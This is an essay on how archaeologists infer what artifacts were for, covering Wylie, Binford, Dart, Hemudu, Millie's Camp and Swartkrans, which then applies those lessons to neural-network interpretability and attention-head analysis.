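Wylie accepts that arguments from analogy are never certain, but argues that some are stronger than others. An analogy is stronger if the source and subject share many properties and differ in few, if the properties occur together in many different sources, and if the conclusion goes only a little beyond the evidence. Even so, a list of shared properties is weak evidence, because the match may be a coincidence. A shared property is relevant when it is causally connected to the property that the archaeologist wants to infer. Wylie calls an analogy based on such a connection relational, and one based only on resemblance formal.

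The depth of a smudge pit is relevant in this way. Skibo and colleagues point out that a fire at the bottom of a deep, narrow hole gets little air, so it smoulders without flames that could burn a hide. An observer saw that Ojibwe people smoking a hide over a metal bucket had to watch the fire carefully to prevent such flames. Ancient and modern pits also both lie near houses, but this resemblance supports the argument much less, because people do many things near their houses.

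Even when an analogy rests on a causal connection in its source, that connection must also hold in its subject. Stone gorgets are thin, polished objects from North America with holes through them and curved edges. The archaeologist Curren noticed that they closely resemble the "ribs" with which modern potters shape clay. No modern rib is made of stone, but he showed that potters use many materials and choose their ribs mainly for shape, so his analogy had a causal basis. Gorgets would probably have shaped clay very well, but Starna found that many come from sites that are older than pottery or have no sign of potters at work.

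James Hill thought that the larger rooms in a prehistoric pueblo were for living in, as in modern pueblos, because living and cooking require space, light and ventilation. He tested this analogy from the start by working out what else people should have left in such rooms, and he found most of it. But pollen and other plant remains were not where he expected them in the food-preparation areas. Wylie considers this failure one of the study's most valuable results because it made archaeologists question whether the ancient inhabitants got their food the same way modern ones do.

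### Can a linking principle test the idea it came from?

In 1967 Binford thought that an analogy could suggest a hypothesis, but that only tests against the archaeological record should decide whether to accept it. If smudge pits were used to smoke hides, he expected to find them at spring and summer camps, because the written accounts put hide smoking in those seasons. But if archaeologists found the pits at winter camps, that might mean either that the pits were not for hides or that Mississippian people smoked hides in winter, so the test relies on the analogy it is supposed to check.

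Binford later conceded the point and wrote that archaeologists could not use the record to test the meanings they had assigned to it. They had to establish those meanings separately, by research in the present. This is the main reason he came to emphasize middle-range theory so strongly.

Some critics drew the more radical conclusion that if every observation depends on theory, an archaeologist may find only what the theory leads them to look for. Wylie takes this risk seriously in *How Archaeological Evidence Bites Back*, since archaeologists need layers of interpretation to turn finds into evidence and may recognise only the finds that fit their expectations. But an observation can depend on theory without depending on the theory under test. The philosopher Peter Kosso held that a test is fair only if the principles used to interpret the evidence have support that doesn't come from the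 hypothesis.

A radiocarbon date meets the condition easily. It relies on a good deal of theory about carbon decay, but none of that theory depends on assumptions about hides. An archaeologist would violate the condition by counting a site as a hide-working camp because it had smudge pits, then concluding that smudge pits occur at hide-working camps. Most cases fall between these two, so it helps to ask whether each principle would still hold if the hypothesis were false. Hill based his expectations about pollen on his own assumptions about pueblo life, and the pollen still did not appear where he expected it.

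### Does the present resemble the past?

Archaeologists take their linking principles from the present, and the past may have worked differently. On the American Plains, for example, Europeans met nomadic hunters, and scholars assumed that nobody could ever have lived in such a dry region any other way. Excavations by William Duncan Strong and Waldo Wedel in the 1930s showed that settled farmers had once lived there. The environment was much the same and some of the later peoples descended from these farmers, yet the way of life had changed completely.

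Richard Gould's solution was to give up analogy and rely on laws of nature. Gravity and the need for food and water affected people in the past just as they do now. Wylie replies that such laws settle only a few questions, such as how a material became worn when only one process could have caused that kind of wear. To explain anything more, Gould still relied on an analogy between human customs and the biological adaptations of other species.

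The worry therefore applies to some inferences more than others. Christopher Hawkes suggested in 1954 that archaeologists can infer techniques fairly reliably, ways of getting food less so, and social and religious life least of all. The steps in the smudge-pit argument also vary widely in reliability. A fire in a deep hole was as short of air in AD 1100 as it is today. But the claims that people smoked hides in spring and that women did the work are about customs, and most of the accounts that support them were written more than 700 years later. Binford had one find that helped connect the archaeological evidence with the written accounts. Excavators at Bayou Goula in Louisiana found a deposit of burned corncobs in a village that they dated to between 1700 and 1739 and attributed to close relatives of the Natchez. A French writer described the Natchez smoking hides over burning maize in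 1753.

A principle also applies more reliably to new cases if it includes the conditions on which it depends. As Gamble describes it, *Willow Smoke and Dogs' Tails* (Binford, 1980) compared hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari with groups in the Arctic and related the differences between their settlements to the length of the growing season and the distribution of food. An archaeologist who can estimate the growing season at an ancient site from other evidence then has some basis for choosing between the two settlement patterns. The choice may still be wrong, but it no longer depends on assuming that ancient hunters resembled whichever modern group researchers had studied.

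### What middle-range theory leaves out

Binford took the term "middle-range theory" from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it more broadly, for theories of intermediate generality that would connect the grandest ideas about society with detailed studies of particular cases. Raab and Goodyear (1984), in *Middle-Range Theory in Archaeology*, complain that archaeologists had come to use the term almost exclusively for principles about how sites form. They thought this endangered theory, because explaining how remains got into the ground does not explain why people behaved as they did.

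Shott (1998), in *Status and Role of Formation Theory in Contemporary Archaeological Practice*, agrees that Binford's usage differs from Merton's and proposes calling what Binford had in mind "formation theory". But he thinks archaeologists of every school need it, whatever they call it.

Skibo and colleagues excavated six smudge pits at Gete Odena, an Ojibwe settlement on an island in Lake Superior, and dated them to between about 1810 and 1850. Formation theory can explain how the pits came to contain charred pine cones, but someone who knew exactly how the pits worked still might not know why people were smoking so many hides. The group explained this by the fur trade. Beaver had become scarce by the 1830s, so traders bought more deerskins, and newcomers to the region needed moccasins. Smoked leather suited moccasins because it stays soft after repeated wetting.

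The postprocessual archaeologists of the 1980s were more hostile critics. They stressed meaning and politics and doubted that archaeology could be a neutral science. Shanks and Tilley's *Theory and Method in Archaeology* treats middle-range theory as another failed cure for subjectivity. It argues that archaeologists can learn from facts only the answers to the questions they ask, and that a scholar who classifies megaliths knows them in the same sense that a witch hunter knows witches. Ian Hodder argued that material things have meanings specific to each culture that general rules about behaviour will miss.

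Tschauner (1996), in *Middle-Range Theory, Behavioral Archaeology, and Postempiricist Philosophy of Science in Archaeology*, replies that the critics use the same kind of reasoning when they interpret actual remains, and tacitly rely on the same middle-range principles. Hodder's own work supports this reply. He did ethnoarchaeology, studying how living herders in East Africa arrange their possessions, and he adopted an early version of Wylie's analysis of analogy. It seems hard to avoid such reasoning, because an archaeologist who argues that people put an object to the left of a door for symbolic reasons first has to show that people, rather than a burrowing animal, put it there.

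Tschauner's reply doesn't refute the point about meaning. Experiments can establish how an object's shape and wear depend on its use, but few comparable principles connect an object with what it meant to its owner. The critics may rely on middle-range theory for the early steps of an argument but have little to support the last step, the inference to meaning.

### Chains and cables

If no single linking argument is conclusive, archaeologists may still be able to make a strong case by combining several. In later work Wylie compared this kind of reasoning to a cable, an image borrowed from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A cable can be strong even if each of its strands is thin, whereas a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The strands are separate lines of evidence that lead to the same conclusion. They support it best when they depend on different background knowledge, because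 a mistake in one is then unlikely to produce a matching mistake in another.

The case for hide smoking at Gete Odena has this form:

| Evidence | What it depends on | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, narrow pits with charred pine cones | How fires burn | The pits produced smoke |
| A radiocarbon date and other dating evidence | Radioactive decay, types of trade goods | People used them between about 1810 and 1850 |
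| No sign of handmade pottery at that date | The local history of pottery | Smudging pots is unlikely |
| About 90% of bone fragments from mammals and 2% from fish | How to identify bones | People processed large animals there |
| Descriptions and photographs of Ojibwe hide smoking | The observers' accuracy | Ojibwe people used such pits for hides |
| Traders' inventories that list smoked deerskins | Written records | The region traded in smoked hides |

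The strands of evidence also constrain one another, because the date determines which other evidence is relevant. If the pits had turned out to be 800 years old, the traders' inventories would have been useless, and Munson's alternative would have been a serious possibility again, since people in the region made pottery then. Munson's alternative also fits this site poorly because the mouths of the pits are too wide for the usual local pots of earlier centuries.

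Some of the evidence is weak. The mammal bones are surprising, because the site lies beside one of the best fisheries on that shore, and fish supplied 85% of the bones at another site in the region. But people who hunted deer for meat would also have left mammal bones, and Skibo and colleagues say they can't connect the bones directly with the pits. The lines of evidence also aren't all fully independent, because anyone who excavates a small pit full of charcoal in North America today has probably read Binford, and may look harder for signs of hides than for anything else.

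Independence matters because when two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all hide-smoking sites have no handmade pottery, compared with one in twenty of the sites where people smudged pots in pits. The absence of pottery then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplied by the earlier 1.5 for the pit's form, it turns even odds into 15 to 1 in favor of hide smoking.

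Suppose an archaeologist applies the same rule to the 15 pits at the Toothsome site, multiplying the odds on hides by 1.5 for each pit. The odds come to about 438 to 1. That would be correct if each pit were independent evidence. But if one family dug all the pits in the way it had learned, they would look alike whatever their purpose, and the correct odds would be much closer to 1.5 to 1.

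## How have archaeologists misread what things were for?

Binford may have been wrong about hides, but people certainly dug the smudge pits and burned cobs in them to make smoke. Archaeologists have made larger mistakes from evidence that looked just as good. In three cases, later work showed which assumption was wrong. In a fourth, researchers examined a group of bone tools more carefully, and most of their argument has held up.

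### Dart's bone weapons

In 1925 the anatomist Raymond Dart described the first known fossil of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. He later studied 7,159 pieces of fossil bone from the Makapansgat Limeworks, a cave in South Africa. Most came from antelopes, and some parts of the skeleton were much more common than others. The lower end of the humerus, the upper bone of the front leg, was ten times as common as the upper end. There were many jaws but no tail bones.

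Dart concluded that *Australopithecus* had hunted these animals, carried the useful parts to the cave as tools and weapons, and left the rest where the animals died. The lower end of a humerus would make a good club, and a jaw with its teeth could serve as a saw. Little except skulls remained of the baboons and carnivores, so Dart suggested that the hunters collected heads as trophies.

Dart's argument assumes that all parts of a skeleton survive about equally well unless somebody selects some of them, which he had no reason to question at the time. C. K. Brain, who spent 40 years studying the bones in African caves, discovered by accident that this is false, as he recounts in a chapter of Pickering, Schick and Toth's *Breathing Life into Fossils* (2007). In 1965 he visited a research station in the Namib Desert and noticed goat bones around the nearby villages of the Nama people. The villagers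 ate the goats, broke the bones for their marrow and threw what was left to their dogs. Brain returned the next year and collected 2,373 pieces, from at least 64 goats. Of the 128 humeri that 64 goats would have, he found about 82 of the lower ends, or 64%, but none of the upper ends.

The lower ends survived because the dogs could chew up only the upper ends, not because anyone had selected them. The upper end of a goat's humerus is wide, thin-walled and spongy, with a specific gravity of about 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the lower end. It also fuses to the shaft at about three years of age rather than one, and the villagers killed many of their goats at just under a year old. Brain found that the denser ends of the other limb bones also survived more often. The survival rates he calculated for Dart's antelopes were very similar to those for the goats.

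Dart had treated the missing bones at Makapansgat as evidence that *Australopithecus* chose certain bones as tools. But the same parts go missing when nobody is choosing tools, so their absence isn't evidence of toolmaking. The goat bones don't prove that *Australopithecus* never touched the bones at Makapansgat, since people had handled the goats too.

Researchers had to study living animals to find out what had collected the bones. Field studies have shown that spotted, brown and striped hyenas all carry large numbers of bones to their dens, a behaviour Dart had dismissed in a 1956 paper on "the myth of the bone-accumulating hyaena". Brown hyenas also often leave the skulls of small prey whole, so a collection of intact skulls need not be the work of head-hunters. Their dens in the Kalahari contained nearly undamaged skulls of six jackals, 11 bat-eared foxes and four caracals. According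 to Brain, most specialists now think that striped hyenas brought most of the Makapansgat bones to the cave, with some help from porcupines and leopards.

Dart also cited the polish on some of the bones, which he attributed to handling. Brain found pointed, polished bones around the Nama villages too, and took them for tools until the villagers told him they didn't use bone tools. These pseudo-tools, as Brain called them, were most common where feet disturbed the sand, for example around a water hole where 460 goats drank every day. The surface of a bone turns chalky in the desert, and moving sand rubs the chalky layer away, leaving the bone worn and shiny. If a bone is partly buried upright, only the exposed end becomes polished, which makes it look very much like a tool with a working tip.

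### The Hemudu shoulder blades

The supposed tools at Makapansgat were probably not tools, but the Hemudu people, who lived in eastern China about 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, certainly did make tools from the shoulder blades of water buffalo and deer. They cut grooves and holes in many of them to tie on handles. Most Chinese archaeologists identified these tools as *si*, the spades described in ancient Chinese texts. Some of the tools have two prongs, and a stone carving from AD 151 shows the Divine Farmer, who taught people agriculture, with a two-pronged implement. Excavators had also found a lot of rice at the Hemudu site, so archaeologists concluded that the Hemudu people farmed and tilled their fields.

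The archaeologists assumed that tools of the same shape did the same work, although the carving is at least 3,000 years younger than the tools. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Functionality and Morphology*, note that people elsewhere have used shoulder blades to soften hides, process bark, straighten shafts and clear snow. The researchers therefore made 21 bone tools and used two on hide, two on bark and 17 for digging in 11 fields with different soils. They had no experience of this kind of digging, so they hired 33 local farmers and labourers who had grown up using hand tools.

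Tools with a straight edge dug well in soft, wet soil, but sank only about two centimetres per stroke in very compact soil. Two-pronged tools were awkward even in soft soil, because most of the earth slipped between the prongs when the workers tried to turn it over. But these tools were very good for softening strips of hide and separating bark fibres.

This showed what the shapes could do. To find out what people had done with the original tools, the group compared the wear on them with that on the replicas. Digging usually left long scratches of various widths and small breaks along the edge, and the wear continued into the hollows of the surface. The group could identify the wear on 80 of the 155 ancient tools. Fifty had been used on soil, and the other 30 on hide or plant fibre. Only seven of the 80 had two prongs and no straight edge, and six of those had been used on hide or fibre.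 The shape that looked most like the Divine Farmer's implement was therefore a poor sign of digging.

Xie and colleagues conclude that no more than half of the tools were spades. Their counts don't quite establish this, since the 75 tools without identifiable wear may include more spades. Use-wear on bone can also be ambiguous. None of the ancient wear exactly matched the wear from the experiments, and one replica, after eight minutes of digging, had a polish similar to that from hide. Many of the ancient tools were probably used for several jobs, and later use may have removed the traces of earlier use.

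The old interpretation was partly right. The wear on most of the digging tools resembled that from rice fields or similar soils, so some Hemudu people probably tilled with them. Farming on a large scale this way would have been hard, because tilling the 6.3 hectares of early rice fields at Tianluoshan, another Hemudu site, could have used up as many as 200 tools. Studies of diet also indicate that these communities produced only some of their food and ate a wide range of other things.

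In this case, shape was useful evidence once somebody had tested it. The resemblance to the carving is only what Wylie would call a formal analogy. But soil falls between two prongs for the same physical reasons now as in the Neolithic, so the experiments could show which jobs the tools were badly suited to.

### Millie's Camp

Robson Bonnichsen studied a recently abandoned Cree camp near the mining town of Grande Cache in Alberta, Canada. He mapped the camp, recorded the objects in it, and inferred what had happened there without consulting anyone who had lived in it. He then asked Millie, a former resident, whether he was right. He published the results in 1973.

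Bonnichsen identified ten activity areas, including two tent areas, two cooking areas and two rubbish areas. He inferred that two families had lived in the camp, with a man, a woman and a boy in the south and a man, a woman, a boy and a baby in the north. He thought the southern family had stayed longer and spread into the northern part after the other family left.

In fact there was only one family. Millie lived in the camp with her teenage daughter and her eight-year-old son. Her husband and two older sons worked in the coal mines and came at weekends, when the older sons slept in the second tent. Activity had shifted to the north of the camp because somebody had shot a deer and brought it there to process.

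Bonnichsen also got several details wrong. The camp had no horse corral where he had marked one. He mistook a strip of rawhide for a snow goggle, but it was used to stretch hides. He also mistook pieces of dynamite wire for snares, but someone had been playing with them. He had suggested that carvings on some trees were symbols of a nearby power line, but Millie's daughter had made them, and they were apparently not symbolic.

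Lucas and Olsen, in *The Case Study in Archaeological Theory* (2022), point out that many of Bonnichsen's interpretations were correct. He correctly inferred that there were two tents, that people slept in both, that the activity moved north, and that the residents bought goods with money and also hunted. His estimate of seven people was close to the actual six. He went wrong when he put these facts together, because he assumed that two sets of living areas meant two families. A single family whose members come and go can leave the same layout.

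Bonnichsen discussed only the incorrect interpretations, writing that the correct ones did not need discussion. Lucas and Olsen object that this helped to turn the study into a warning about how badly archaeologists can go wrong. The objection seems right to me, because we can't tell from a list of errors alone how often such inferences succeed or which kinds are most reliable. Blind trials of use-wear analysis are more informative because they count both successes and errors.

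Lucas and Olsen also complain more broadly that Bonnichsen made little use of most of the 171 finds he listed, which included toys, hair curlers and a jar of VapoRub, because he was looking for families and other social units. They ask why he treated Millie's memory as more reliable than the objects. Her memory is probably the best evidence of who slept in which tent. But Bonnichsen consulted her only after he had finished his interpretation, and only on the questions that interested him, so she may have been able to correct or add much more.

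### The Swartkrans bone tools

Brain's experience with pseudo-tools made him cautious when his own excavation produced bones that looked like tools. Between 1979 and 1986 his team found 68 of them at Swartkrans, a South African cave, in layers about 1 to 1.8 million years old. Most tapered to a smooth point. The wear reminded Brain of the metal screwdrivers his team was using to dig, so he wondered whether the bones had been digging tools.

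He tested the idea on the hillside outside, using pieces of wildebeest bone to dig up edible bulbs and tubers. Each plant took 14 to 30 minutes to dig up, and four hours of digging produced wear like that on the fossils. Pat Shipman, a specialist in worn bone, compared the fossils with two of the experimental tools under an electron microscope and found the wear strikingly similar. Three of the fossils also had a polish on top of the scratches, which she and Brain attributed to rubbing something soft, probably animal skin.

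Brain showed the bones to Dart, then over 90. Dart reminded Brain that he had always said *Australopithecus* made bone tools, and was disappointed to hear that these were for digging. Early relatives of humans had used bone tools after all, but the bones from Makapansgat were not good evidence of this.

Lucinda Backwell and Francesco d'Errico later re-examined the Swartkrans bones, starting with whether they were tools at all. In *The first use of bone tools* (2004), they compared the wear with 35 reference collections of bones modified by ten non-human agents and found nothing like it. They also checked the other bones from the cave and ruled out the possibility that a natural process had worn all of them, the supposed tools most heavily.

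The width and direction of the scratches did not fit digging for tubers or working skins, the uses Brain and Shipman had proposed. The scratches were closer to those left by digging in fine, evenly sized grains, like the soil of termite mounds. Backwell and d'Errico proposed that the tools were used mainly, and perhaps only, to extract termites.

Their method can also give a negative result. When they examined supposed bone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, they could not distinguish the wear on the edges from natural abrasion, although flaking on a few pieces suggested that someone had shaped them. In *New evidence of bone tool use by Early Pleistocene hominins*, Hanon, d'Errico and colleagues (2021) examined 21,193 bones from Cooper's D, a site near Swartkrans, and identified 12 possible tools. Under the microscope, only one had the scratches at its tip expected from use as a tool.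 Several of the others had a similar shape but were smooth all over, as running water would leave them.

The conclusion that the Swartkrans bones are tools has lasted better than the conclusion about termites. d'Errico and Backwell (2009), in *Assessing the function of early hominin bone tools*, scanned the wear in three dimensions and found marked differences between the tools from Swartkrans and those from Drimolen, another cave in the area. The Drimolen wear was very similar to wear from termite mounds, but also somewhat like wear from processing fruit. They now thought that early hominins, the ancestors and extinct relatives of humans, might have used such tools for termites, tubers and fruit, and for other tasks that nobody had identified.

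The primatologist William McGrew (2021), in *Chimpanzees digging up termites*, criticises the comparison with chimpanzees used to support the termite hypothesis. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems, but nobody has reported them digging up mounds or using bone tools. The experiments also used mounds of *Trinervitermes*, a small termite that squirts noxious chemicals, and McGrew found no confirmed record of chimpanzees eating it. These points weaken the analogy but do not affect the match between the scratches.

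McGrew also suggests that digging in another soil with uniform grains might leave the same scratches. Even if hominins did dig into termite mounds, they may have wanted the soil, which chimpanzees and people sometimes eat and which can contain useful minerals. More precise measurements of the scratches would not settle this, because a tool used to break open a mound would wear the same way whether its user wanted the soil or the termites.

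### Four types of error

| Error | Example | Hidden premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purpose at all | Makapansgat bones as tools and weapons | Some parts are common only if somebody selected them | Goat bones that dogs had chewed |
| Resemblance to a familiar object | Two-pronged Hemudu tools as spades | Tools of the same shape do the same work | Trials with replicas, and wear from hide and plants |
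| One use assumed for a multi-use object | Swartkrans and similar bone tools as termite diggers | Similar tools had one main use | Different wear at Swartkrans and Drimolen |
| Correct parts with a wrong whole | Millie's Camp as the home of two families | Each set of living areas belongs to a separate family | Millie's own account |

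## Which of these arguments carry over to neural networks?

Dart went wrong because he assumed, without testing it, that bones survive about equally well unless somebody selects them. Claims about what a neural network's mechanisms are for also depend on assumptions, which papers usually leave unstated. These assumptions are easier to find if we match each part of Dart's problem to its counterpart in neural networks.

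| Archaeology | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| A stone blade in the ground | The file of weights |
| Making the blade | Training |
| Using the blade | Computing an output for a particular input |
| Resharpening, reuse and trampling | Later training for another task, or rounding the weights to save memory |
| Living communities and experiments with replicas | Other networks that researchers have trained and studied |

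Interpretability researchers have themselves compared their field with neuroscience, anatomy, genetics and evolutionary biology. The comparisons with archaeology and palaeontology are this text's own.

### Two processes behind one set of weights

Making and using a blade both leave marks on it, but using a network leaves none because its weights stay fixed after training. If a company ran a model a billion times on tax forms, its weights would still be identical to those of a copy that nobody had ever run.

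The closest thing to use-wear in a network comes from training, when its errors change the weights. The weights therefore carry traces of the training text, but not of text the model processes after training.

A network's weights determine what it computes from a given input, so a researcher can work that out by arithmetic. Using the weights to infer how the network was trained is much less certain, because many different training histories could have produced the same weights. *How a model got its weights* makes this point about studies that examine only the final version of a model.

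Suppose an attention head formed because it helped to predict closing brackets in computer code. A law firm now uses the model only to summarise letters, where the head keeps track of quotation marks. "This head is for matching brackets" explains why the head exists, but not what it contributes to the summaries. Much of the confusion about purpose comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer the other, such as citing experiments on the firm's letters to refute a claim about why the head formed, or training records to establish what it does for the firm.

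In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says that most work in her field focuses on how a model works, while she studies why it works that way. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes finer distinctions, using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen posed about animal behaviour in 1963: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it is useful for and how it evolved. For a machine, the question about development covers the training data, the architecture and the training method.

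### The linking principles in use

The linking principles behind functional claims differ in what supports them:

- **The algebra of the architecture.** If a head's weights turn a token into a push towards the same token, then attending to that token raises its score.
- **Regularities in other trained networks.** If parts of a certain kind do a certain job in several networks, a similar part does the same job in the next one.
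- **Resemblance.** If a part seems to match a concept that people have, or its wiring looks like a device that people know, then it does what the concept or device suggests.

The algebraic principles need no survey of other networks. Let $h_{t'}$ be the list of numbers that reaches a head from position $t'$, and let $A_{t,t'}$ be the share of its attention that the head gives to that position when it is working on position $t$. Two blocks of weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it carries across. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the head adds

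$$\Delta h_t=\sum_{t'}A_{t,t'}\,W_O W_V h_{t'}$$

to the residual stream. If $u_v$ is the list of weights that the model uses to score token $v$, the head's direct contribution to that score is

$$u_v\cdot\Delta h_t=\sum_{t'}A_{t,t'}\;u_v\cdot(W_O W_V h_{t'})$$

The shares of attention are never negative, so the sign of each term depends only on what the head carries. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of calculation to identify copying heads in their one-layer model.

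The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. For a given input, this step multiplies all the contributions at a position by the same positive number, so it preserves the sign of a head's direct contribution. The size of that contribution, however, depends on the rest of the text. In a deeper model, later parts may also counteract what the head adds. *Zoom In*, an introduction to circuits, describes a similar trade-off in which claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics but cover much less than claims about the whole model's behaviour. The principle that a fire in a deep, narrow pit gives off smoke is just as secure, but it doesn't show what the smoke was for.

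Observations of other networks support principles in the same way that Binford's observations of living hunters did. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Over 100 million tokens, it found that 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and the paper used patterns in their weights to infer functions such as switching off attention heads or changing how certain the model is about the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models at three stages of training. It found that such neurons were very stable, particularly in the deeper layers, and that ablating them significantly affected the models' predictions.

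This is a good but limited reason to expect similar neurons in a sixth GPT-2 model, because five is a small sample. If a type of neuron appeared in only 55% of all training runs, it would still turn up in all five about 5% of the time. The result is also no basis for predicting the other 95% or more of the neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, there is reasonable evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar computational patterns, but less evidence that they represent information in the same way internally.

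Principles based on resemblance have the weakest support. Elhelo and Geva tested heads for 20 chosen operations, and also built an automated system that uses a head's weights to describe in words what it does. People judged the descriptions plausible for most heads. This is useful for finding hypotheses, but a plausible description can still be wrong, as Dart's interpretation of bones as clubs was.

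Even a close match leaves several possibilities. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) asks how we would know that a neuron detects dog heads, when it might detect only an ear, an eye, or something unrelated that tends to appear in the same pictures. It adds that researchers can't list all the candidates and test each one, because they don't know the full range of functions a neuron might have.

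Resemblance to a known device can mislead in another way. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a self-described rough note, compares a circuit for recognising dog heads facing different directions with a "toggle switch" in genetics. In the genetic version, two genes suppress each other and each reinforces itself, so a cell settles into one of two states and stays there. The image network has similar connections, but they are spread over successive layers and signals pass through them only once, so the circuit can favour one direction over the other but can't hold a state over time. Someone who inferred its function from the wiring diagram alone might mistake it for a memory.

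Archaeologists have tried to reduce their reliance on resemblance. *Reconstructing Pompeian Households* (2012) criticizes the way ideas about what Roman objects were for often come from tradition and from what an object reminds researchers of. It instead groups types of object by what else excavators found in the same rooms. Two types that never occur together can still share a group if they occur with the same other things. An interpretability researcher could likewise group neurons by which others are active at the same time, before naming any of them. Somebody would still have to work out what each group does, but the grouping would no longer depend on the names.

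### What is easier with networks

The blades archaeologists study are often worn or broken, but a researcher who has a network's weights has the complete network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that researchers can therefore record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, change any part, and share exact copies. People at different institutions all call the same neuron in one image network a car detector, and any of them can check whether it is one. In one case, researchers wrote a large piece of a network by hand and spliced it into the original, whereas an archaeologist can only compare a replica with the ancient tool.

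Researchers can also repeat a network's training, which may help most with establishing selected-effect functions. Amundson and Lauder argue in *Function without purpose* (1994) that biologists can almost never identify past selection on a particular structure. But a developer can save snapshots of a network throughout training, then retrain it with one kind of text removed and see whether the same part forms. Selected-effect functions, the hardest kind to establish for a heart, may therefore be easier to establish for an attention head.

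Few people can do this with the most important models. Saphra says that companies rarely give outsiders access to snapshots from training, and that the chance to compare more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Without the snapshots or the training data, an outside researcher has to infer a model's history from the finished model, much as an archaeologist infers the past from what remains.

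### What is harder with networks

Bonnichsen could check his account of the camp by asking Millie. A neural network's developers can't say what each part is for, so the closest substitute for Millie is the model itself. Barez and colleagues report that language models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations, without being trained to do so. But another study found that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting that of other models. Barez and colleagues also report that a model can pass standard tests of explaining another model's activations without any access to them. A model's account of its own workings is therefore at best a lead, and it needs more checking than Millie's memory did.

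The parts of a network are also harder to identify. An archaeologist can usually tell where one tool ends and the next begins, and knows that the tools' owners needed food, shelter and clothing. In a network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it may not be the right unit to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the units that matter with subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could find them. Some of these units may not correspond to anything people have a word for. A linking principle that starts from human concepts would then either miss the unit or name it after the nearest familiar thing, as happened with the two-pronged tools from Hemudu.

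The third difficulty is that reference cases from one network may not carry over to another. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* reports that every vision network examined had neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. In some of the largest, however, several more specialised types seemed to have replaced the general one. A catalogue of parts from one network may therefore fit a larger network badly, and a new architecture may not have the same kinds of parts. For example, an algebraic principle about attention heads doesn't apply to a network without them.

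Palaeontologists face this problem with conodonts, extinct animals known mostly from tiny tooth-like fossils. *Conodonts* warns that functional analysis can be reduced to speculation when nobody knows how a fossil is related to living animals and researchers have to rely on analogy alone. Even mechanical studies of dinosaur jaws, which seem to depend only on physics, would probably be impossible if no living animal had jaws. For a new kind of network, researchers can at least train and study small versions before making claims about the large one.

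### Neuroscience, evolution and fossils

Neuroscience is the most familiar model for the field. Its methods include recording from neurons, stimulating them and switching them off, all of which are much easier in a network. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. The comparable part of one image network has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, because it reuses the same weights at every position in the picture, so researchers can study them all. These methods are good at showing what a network does now, but they don't reveal why it came to do it that way.

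Evolutionary biologists recommend studying that history. Saphra argues for comparing snapshots from training, and for using the random differences between training runs to find out which structures go with which behaviour. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she accepts that studying finished models can support simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property. She notes that even ancient people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood, though they also wrongly thought that brains were for cooling.

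The comparison with evolution can also refer to the history of the research field. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes how successive conferences keep the designs that work well on real problems. This selection may explain why so many networks contain attention heads, but not why a particular head copies names.

Palaeontology is the closest match for someone who has only the weights. In a 1959 lecture, the palaeontologist Martin Rudwick proposed studying a puzzling fossil like "a piece of machinery of unknown purpose". He compared this to inferring what an unwound clock is for from the fact that its hands would mark time accurately and be nearly useless for anything else. Rudwick (2017), in *Functional Morphology in Paleobiology*, recalls the method he developed from this idea. For each function a structure might have had, he worked out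 the design that would perform it best with the materials available. He called this design the paradigm and compared it with the fossil. For example, brachiopods, which are marine animals with two-part shells, could keep large particles out in only three ways: a mesh, a grille or a long narrow slit. Features that other palaeontologists had dismissed as ornament turned out to fit these designs.

The method suits attention heads surprisingly well. An ideal copying head would raise the score of whichever token it attends to without changing any others. No head in GPT-2 Small can do this, because the model has 50,257 tokens and everything a head carries must pass through just 64 numbers. Even the paradigm, the best copying head possible under this limit, must therefore change the scores of other tokens too. A researcher who compared a real head with the ideal instead of the paradigm might mistake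 these side effects for a second function.

Rudwick acknowledged that a close match with a paradigm shows only that a structure could have performed a function efficiently. He inferred that it did perform the function by analogy with living animals, whose structures are often well adapted, but we can't assume that gradient descent produces equally efficient parts. He also held that the method can never show that a structure had no function, because a poor match might only mean that nobody had thought of the right one. Plotnick and Baumiller (2000) write in *Invention by evolution* that palaeontologists have since replaced paradigms with biomechanics, which calculates how a structure would behave under physical forces. Researchers can do the equivalent for a neural network by running it.

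## How much can be read from the weights alone?

A researcher can learn a lot about a network before running it, by multiplying its weights together. Attention heads are the easiest place to start because nearly everything a head computes is a sum of products.

### What an attention head's weights determine

A head's output depends on how much attention each token gets and on what the head adds for a token that gets it. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues treated these as separate calculations with separate weights. The product $W_OW_V$, which appeared earlier in the formula for copying heads, determines what the head adds. Two further blocks of weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where it attends. When the head is working on position $t$, it gives position $t'$ the attention score

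$$s_{t,t'}=(W_Qh_t)\cdot(W_Kh_{t'})=h_t^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,h_{t'}$$

and then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{t,t'}=\frac{e^{s_{t,t'}}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

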